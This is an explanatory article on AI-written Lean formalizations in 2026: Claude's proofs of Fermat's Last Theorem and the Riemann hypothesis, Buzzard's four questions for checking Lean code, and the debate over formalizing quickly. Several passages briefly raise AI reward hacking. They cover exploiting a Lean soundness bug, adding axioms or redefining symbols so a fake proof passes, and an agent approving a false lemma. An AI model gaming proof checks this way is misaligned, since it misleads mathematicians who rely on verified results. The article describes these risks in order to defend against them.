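Buzzard challenged people to state more, and said that getting anywhere near 100% looked formidable. One obstacle he named was defining cuspidal automorphic representations for connected reductive groups. Claude had failed to define these groups correctly when Lean forum users tried it in February.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

When that post appeared, Claude was more than halfway through a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic announced the finished proof on 4 September. Buzzard had recently guessed that some tool might manage this within five years.

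Dozens of Claude agents had worked on the Fermat formalization from 7 to 17 August. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform built by Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, and his group at Columbia University. The platform keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent can prove one statement while assuming those it depends on, which other agents prove separately. People occasionally set priorities ("Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority"), but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line goal.

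The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, about 2.5 million of them generated boilerplate. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Claude followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 exposition of the original proof. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution for a prime p, the numbers would define an unusual elliptic curve, called the Frey curve. A theorem of Barry Mazur rules out one way this curve could be degenerate. The method of Wiles and Taylor then shows that the curve comes from a modular form, and a theorem of Ken Ribet shows that a related form of level 2 must also exist. No such form exists, so the equation has no solution.

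The argument in Claude's code works for primes from 17 upwards. Four mathematicians had already formalized the theorem for the "regular" odd primes, which include all the odd primes below 17.

Claude drew on Buzzard's project but did not complete it, because the project follows a later proof, based on ideas of Chandrashekhar Khare, Taylor and others. The opening steps of Claude's formalization follow the plan that Buzzard's group had published, and Claude adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and the one on regular primes.

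Anthropic's log of the run is also relevant to Christian Szegedy's claim that AI would discover its own bad definitions by trying to use them. Agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone attempted a proof, and they caught several false ones early. On the last morning, one agent admitted approving a false lemma after another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued through. The agents kept making mistakes to the end but still reached a correct theorem, much as Szegedy predicted. This doesn't show that every definition along the way is the one mathematicians would want.

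### How Buzzard checked it, and what he concluded

Buzzard was at a music festival in Wales with little phone signal when Anthropic emailed him. He took the sender for a crank and learned the news a week later. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he recalls that he put the code in a sandbox, tried to compile it and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

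The code compiled there, although it took nearly 20 times as long as mathlib. Buzzard also ran comparator, a program that Anthropic had used to confirm that the theorem matches mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also looked for cheating. He had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then inspected the 100 or so lines it found, which defined a convenience tactic. He judged it extremely unlikely that a hack had completed the proof.

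As with the group scheme, the statement was the easy part, since mathlib already had it. Checking the 13-million-line proof took a lot of computing power, but Buzzard didn't have to read it.

Buzzard responded the day the news came out, in *FLT* (2026), a Xena post subtitled "Anthropic has beaten me to it". He wrote that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing". He had already been 99.9% sure of the theorem, and as far as he could tell the code faithfully follows the early literature. He was impressed that AI could now formalize thousands of pages of mathematics in 11 days. He expected AI to start formalizing new research as it appears and to make refereeing much less painful.

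He also hoped that machines would go through the Langlands program and flag every incomplete argument, including results that papers assume because they are "known to the experts". His objection to such gaps had brought him to Lean in 2017. Automated formalization could show where an author left out details, though it can't recover them.

Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formal proofs were now "robust enough to be built upon", since the Fermat proof has many layers. In February Joseph Myers had warned that clumsy code would grow ten times longer with every layer. Claude's proof is more than five times the size of mathlib, but the extra length did not stop the agents from finishing. Finishing the proof does not show that other people can build on the code, and Anthropic concedes that mathlib would not accept it in its present form.

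Buzzard joked that he had been given £1 million over five years and wondered whether Anthropic had spent more. The run produced about six billion tokens of output. The Next Web priced the tokens at $300,000, using the public rate for a comparable model. The estimate excludes the researchers' salaries.

Buzzard's own project continues with a different emphasis. Claude had proved more of the theorem than he had promised his funder, but he still had to add number theory to mathlib and write a document that let people explore the modern proof. He doubted that Anthropic would do that, and considered it perhaps the most important part of the grant.

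### Grief and excitement

At lunch at Imperial on 14 July, a colleague who did not share Buzzard's enthusiasm said that such an easy counterexample only showed that people had not thought hard enough about Grothendieck's question. Buzzard had once spent a week on the question himself but did not say so. He thought his colleague was in denial, the first of the five stages of grief.

He extended the comparison on 1 October in another Xena post, *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). He put the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members promise not to publish AI-generated work, under denial. Peter Scholze, who had asked the Lean community to check his own theorem in 2020, is a prominent member and says he will not use AI. Buzzard cited essays by Vladimir Lazić as examples of anger. His example of bargaining was a committee of senior mathematicians that asked AI companies to stop testing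 advanced problems on private models, after news that OpenAI was holding back a large number of significant results. He saw depression everywhere, including in a doctoral student who had been stuck on a lemma until ChatGPT solved it in one attempt, and who wondered what the point of it all was.

Buzzard said he meant none of this as criticism, and that some of these people would deny they were grieving. "Denial" fits his lunch companion better than it fits Scholze, who objects to using AI but doesn't claim that it can't do mathematics. Omer Reingold, a theoretical computer scientist, had made the same comparison two days earlier in *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* (2026). He thought the field was already past denial, and told senior colleagues to "snap out of it".

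Buzzard wrote that he woke up every morning excited about the future of mathematics. His sharpest complaint, as Alonso (2026) summarizes it in *Reseña de «To grieve, or not to grieve? (Mathematics and AI)»*, was that OpenAI, by withholding its results, was making people waste time on problems it had already solved.

Buzzard took Scholze's worry about understanding seriously. Scholze had contrasted the record-breaking elliptic curves of Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun, who gave a geometric explanation, with newer ones that came as bare equations. He said that mathematicians "didn't learn anything really" from the newer ones. Buzzard conceded that the deepest AI proofs usually came with a badly written paper or none at all. He wrote that a Lean proof might give superhuman confidence that the theorem was true, but little clue where the ideas came from.

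## What a Lean check does and does not show, October and November 2026

A few days after Buzzard's post on grief, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. Some people assumed that every paper with Lean code must be correct. Others replied that the code showed very little, because Lean had contained a bug and AI systems cheat on tests.

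On 12 November Buzzard argued on Xena that both views were too simple. He posed four questions about any Lean code, especially code written by AI. Does the formal statement mean what the paper's theorem means? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel? For many of OpenAI's papers nobody had yet answered all four, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

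### Reading the statement

Buzzard illustrated the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, much like this one:

```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

It looks right, but in Lean the natural numbers ℕ include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the claim is false. The code still compiles, because it only defines a claim and offers no proof. The repair is to require positive numbers:

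```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
    3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Anyone who tried to prove the original claim would discover the mistake, since a false claim has no proof. A claim that is too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved. Suppose the statement had required a, b and c to be odd. Then aⁿ + bⁿ would be even and cⁿ would be odd, so they could never be equal. Lean would accept that short proof even if the theorem were named Fermat's Last Theorem.

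A mathematician who knows Lean can catch either mistake by reading a few lines, because mathlib already defines everything in them. Statements about more advanced objects can take far longer to read. The Hodge conjecture concerns which topological features of shapes defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. In November a proposed formal statement of it relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib. Mathlib did not yet define the cycle class map, which connects the smaller shapes to the topological features. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so there is no proof to test the definitions in that code.

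Such a test exists for the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced that its AI system had proved the theorem in Lean. The formal statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and its file imports over 250,000 lines. Buzzard counted about 5,600 of these lines as crucial, because they contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them.

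Buzzard thought that by far the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. In February he had asked for this kind of evidence before he would trust an AI's definition of connected reductive groups. But a proof can fail to reveal that a definition is too loose. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every simple group, it would be trivial to prove that every simple group is on the list.

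Buzzard reported that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, which concerns the multiplicity, a number that measures how singular a point is. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard called the corollary "already an impressive achievement" and stressed that OpenAI had never claimed the code proved more. It seemed to him that the company had published before some formalizations were complete. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) believed that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis also did not state the main result.

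Even when a Lean proof and a written proof establish the same statement, their arguments may differ. In September, OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and published a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also prove a general result, which informally says that faithful translation by AI is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop.

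That result rules out a method guaranteed to translate everything faithfully, but a person can still check one translated statement. The formal theorem has its own proof in Lean, so the mismatch doesn't cast doubt on it. However, the mismatch does mean that a reader of OpenAI's paper can't treat the Lean check as a referee's report on the paper's argument.

### From compiling to comparing

Buzzard's second question is the simplest, though the Fermat proof was too big for his own computer. The answer can change over time. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by AI models applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Two files had stopped compiling under newer releases of Lean. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions for checking the files specified which release to use.

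Code can compile without proving its theorem in any useful sense. Here is an extreme case, using the repaired statement:

```
axiom shortcut : FermatClaim

theorem fermat : FermatClaim := shortcut

#print axioms fermat
```

The first line assumes Fermat's Last Theorem, and the second "proves" it from that assumption. Lean accepts both. The last line asks Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem, and `shortcut` appears in the list, as would a gap left with `sorry`. A finished proof should normally list only the three standard axioms:

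- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a construction groups related objects together, related objects become equal.
- `Classical.choice`: Lean's form of the axiom of choice.

The list describes one particular proof. Artificial Wasteland found a one-line theorem about even numbers that used two axioms in one release of Lean and all three in the next. The theorem had not changed, but Lean had found a different proof of a routine fact that the theorem relied on.

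Listing axioms protects against honest mistakes more reliably than against cheating. For instance, a file could redefine the symbol `^` so that a familiar-looking statement meant something much easier to prove. In their reference manual, Lean's developers group unreviewed AI-generated proofs with "malicious" code and recommend always checking such code with comparator, the program Buzzard ran on the Fermat proof.

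According to Lean's documentation, a comparator user puts a trusted statement in a "challenge" file and the code under test in a "solution" file, and lists the permitted axioms. The program then checks that the solution proves the trusted statement using only those axioms. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Buzzard named comparator, with its `--paranoid` mode, as the tool for his third and fourth questions.

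Comparator doesn't check whether the challenge itself is right. If the challenge required a, b and c to be odd, a proof of that easy theorem would pass. Kernel checks also don't show whether the prose describing a theorem matches its formal statement. Six kernels accepted all 26 of Artificial Wasteland's files, but AI agents that compared the site's prose with the formal statements found 13 places where the prose overstated what the files proved. They left about 20 smaller mismatches for later. This was one small site's audit of itself, and no person did the comparison.

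### Could Lean itself be wrong?

Buzzard's fourth question concerns a real problem, because Lean had a soundness bug in 2026. Such a bug can let a proof checker accept a false proof, and an AI system rewarded for producing proofs that Lean accepts might find one and exploit it.

The usual protection is to run the finished proof through several kernels written by different people. June slides by Lean (2026) list the official kernel in C++, two in Rust and one in Lean itself. A coding error in one kernel is unlikely to appear in all of them. But they all implement the same logic, so they would share any flaw in it.

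Thomas Hales, from whom Buzzard had first heard of Lean, explained its logic in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). He writes that Lean uses a dialect of a type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into this type theory, and how to translate one dialect of the type theory back into set theory with extra axioms. The extra axioms assert that inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist.

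A contradiction in Werner's dialect would therefore produce a contradiction in this slightly stronger set theory. Hales considers this "some reassurance" for mathematicians who are used to set theory. It covers the logic on paper, but not whether a particular kernel implements that logic correctly. A newer checker, con-leche, helps with implementation because it comes with a machine-checked proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. That machine-checked proof itself assumes set theory.

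### Arguments over speed

A formal proof can pass all these tests and still be of little use. Buzzard and six other experts in formalization made this argument in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, a joint post of 16 October (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). The group included Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led the Liquid Tensor Experiment. All seven wanted a formal version of almost all mathematics, and they wanted AI systems to write formal proofs as they worked and discard each wrong step as soon as Lean rejected it. But they were "deeply concerned" by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible.

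Avigad and colleagues' main example is sphere packing. A team was formalizing Maryna Viazovska's solution in 8 dimensions when, in February, the company Math Inc, in their words, "tried to hijack" the project and finished the proof with AI. The original team tried to clean up the generated code but found it easier to discard it and write better code, still with plenty of AI help. Avigad and colleagues thought that Anthropic's Fermat code probably had little lasting value either, although Buzzard had told Anthropic in September that AI-written proofs were robust enough to build on. Nobody had seriously doubted either theorem, so a formal proof was worth having only if people could use it to generalize the result or connect it with other mathematics.

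The authors thought a rushed effort could do worse than waste money. If AI companies announced a formal version of every theorem, researchers might lose the incentive to write good ones, and the habits and institutions that support careful work might break down. They warned that this could set the field back decades, and that a poor formalization of existing results was worse than none. They gave no measurements to support such a strong forecast, but the sphere-packing team's experience shows that generated code can be harder to reuse than to replace.

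A curated library and generated code differ partly in size. By Hales's figures, mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines, or about eight lines per theorem. The Fermat proof has about 440 lines per theorem, although the theorems may not have been counted in the same way. The more important difference is in the definitions. Mathlib's reviewers choose them with later users in mind, while an AI system working towards a single theorem only needs definitions that let it finish the proof.

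One argument for speed is that the old method was slow. Hales says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and that researchers had long dreamed of automating the job. On 8 September Jared Lichtman launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project to translate "all known math into formal code", and invited people to imagine the next trillion lines, which would be 400,000 times the size of mathlib. Supporters can also point out that generated code can be shortened, as when pruning cut Math Inc's proof of the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

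The stronger argument concerns new results, where people do not yet know whether the proof is right. Avigad and colleagues acknowledged that the Lean proof had played a key role for Navier–Stokes, because it left little doubt about a result whose written proof was "mostly incomprehensible". A mathematician with a long unpublished paper needs similar assurance. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, a guest post on Buzzard's blog, Taylor (2026) describes dividing a paper of more than 100 pages into five or six parts and formalizing them as checkpoints, which lets him take bigger risks. He says about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI had formalized his papers correctly. Buzzard wrote in an introduction that he probably would not have believed any of this in 2024.

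Taylor also gives an example suggesting that speed and quality do not always conflict. His colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to help build a reusable library for Banach lattices, a type of ordered space studied in analysis, and had the core theory in place within two months. Taylor still thinks slower, human-led work to mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem. His account suggests that quick proofs can serve as checks on new work while people focus on the definitions that others will reuse.

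The mathematician David Bessis had a deeper objection to unreadable formal proofs, which he called "Mathslop". He argued earlier in 2026 that the point of pure mathematics is to change how people see the world, and that copying a result does not do this. He granted that knowing a theorem is true has some value before anyone understands why, as long as mathematicians keep looking for the reason. He also made an exception for theorems that may have no conceptual proof, such as the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Every known proof of it relies on a computer to check a large number of cases.

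### The Riemann hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard posted his questions, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Without a paper, there could be no mismatch of the kind Bastounis and colleagues had found, but readers had only the code.

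The statement was short, and mathlib already contained it. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The zeta function takes a complex number s and encodes information about the primes. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the third line excludes these "trivial" zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because the function is undefined at 1, but Lean has to give it a value there, much as mathlib sets 1/0 to 0.

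Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the code the same day. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the copy of mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, which rules out a doctored definition of the zeta function. One of the independent kernels, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in under half an hour.

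Sutherland put the chance that anything was wrong at "approximately zero". Buzzard was more cautious and said that people were still waiting for a successful comparator run (Faisal 2026, *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'*). He had set the same test for OpenAI's papers.

The comparator run succeeded, and on 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions in turn. Experts had already vetted mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Comparator and a second, independent program confirmed that the code proved exactly mathlib's statement. Several kernels, including con-leche, accepted the proof, working from an exported copy that malicious code in the original files could not affect.

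In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. By that definition Alpöge's code is not a proof, although their argument gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities had not claimed to understand the code either, and said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas.
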